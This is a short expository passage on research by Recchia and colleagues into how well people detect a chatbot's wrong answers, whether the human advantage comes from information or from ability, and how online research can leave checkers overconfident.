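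Some participants did catch mistakes without knowing the subject, since people can notice that two statements conflict even when they lack the relevant facts. Each participant was given one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Participants therefore exposed about a fifth of the wrong answers by questioning the chatbot.

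When people rely on knowledge the model lacks, their success suggests a difference in information. A nurse who knows a drug's maximum dose will notice that a model has recommended twice as much. Another nurse who doesn't know the dose may miss the error, but nobody would say that the two differ in their ability to detect errors. A model might also catch the mistake if given the dose. Researchers could test this by giving people and models the same facts and seeing whether the gap closes. Recchia and colleagues expect people's advantage in knowledge to shrink as models become more capable, which would not happen if people had an ability that models could never acquire.

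Access to information doesn't guarantee that a checker will use it well. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online for about 20 minutes each and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Some knowledge is also hard to look up, such as knowing that a colleague rounds figures up or that a particular laboratory thermometer reads too high. People may keep an advantage over models for a long time because of such knowledge. That advantage would show a difference in kind only if a model still missed the resulting error after someone told it about the thermometer.
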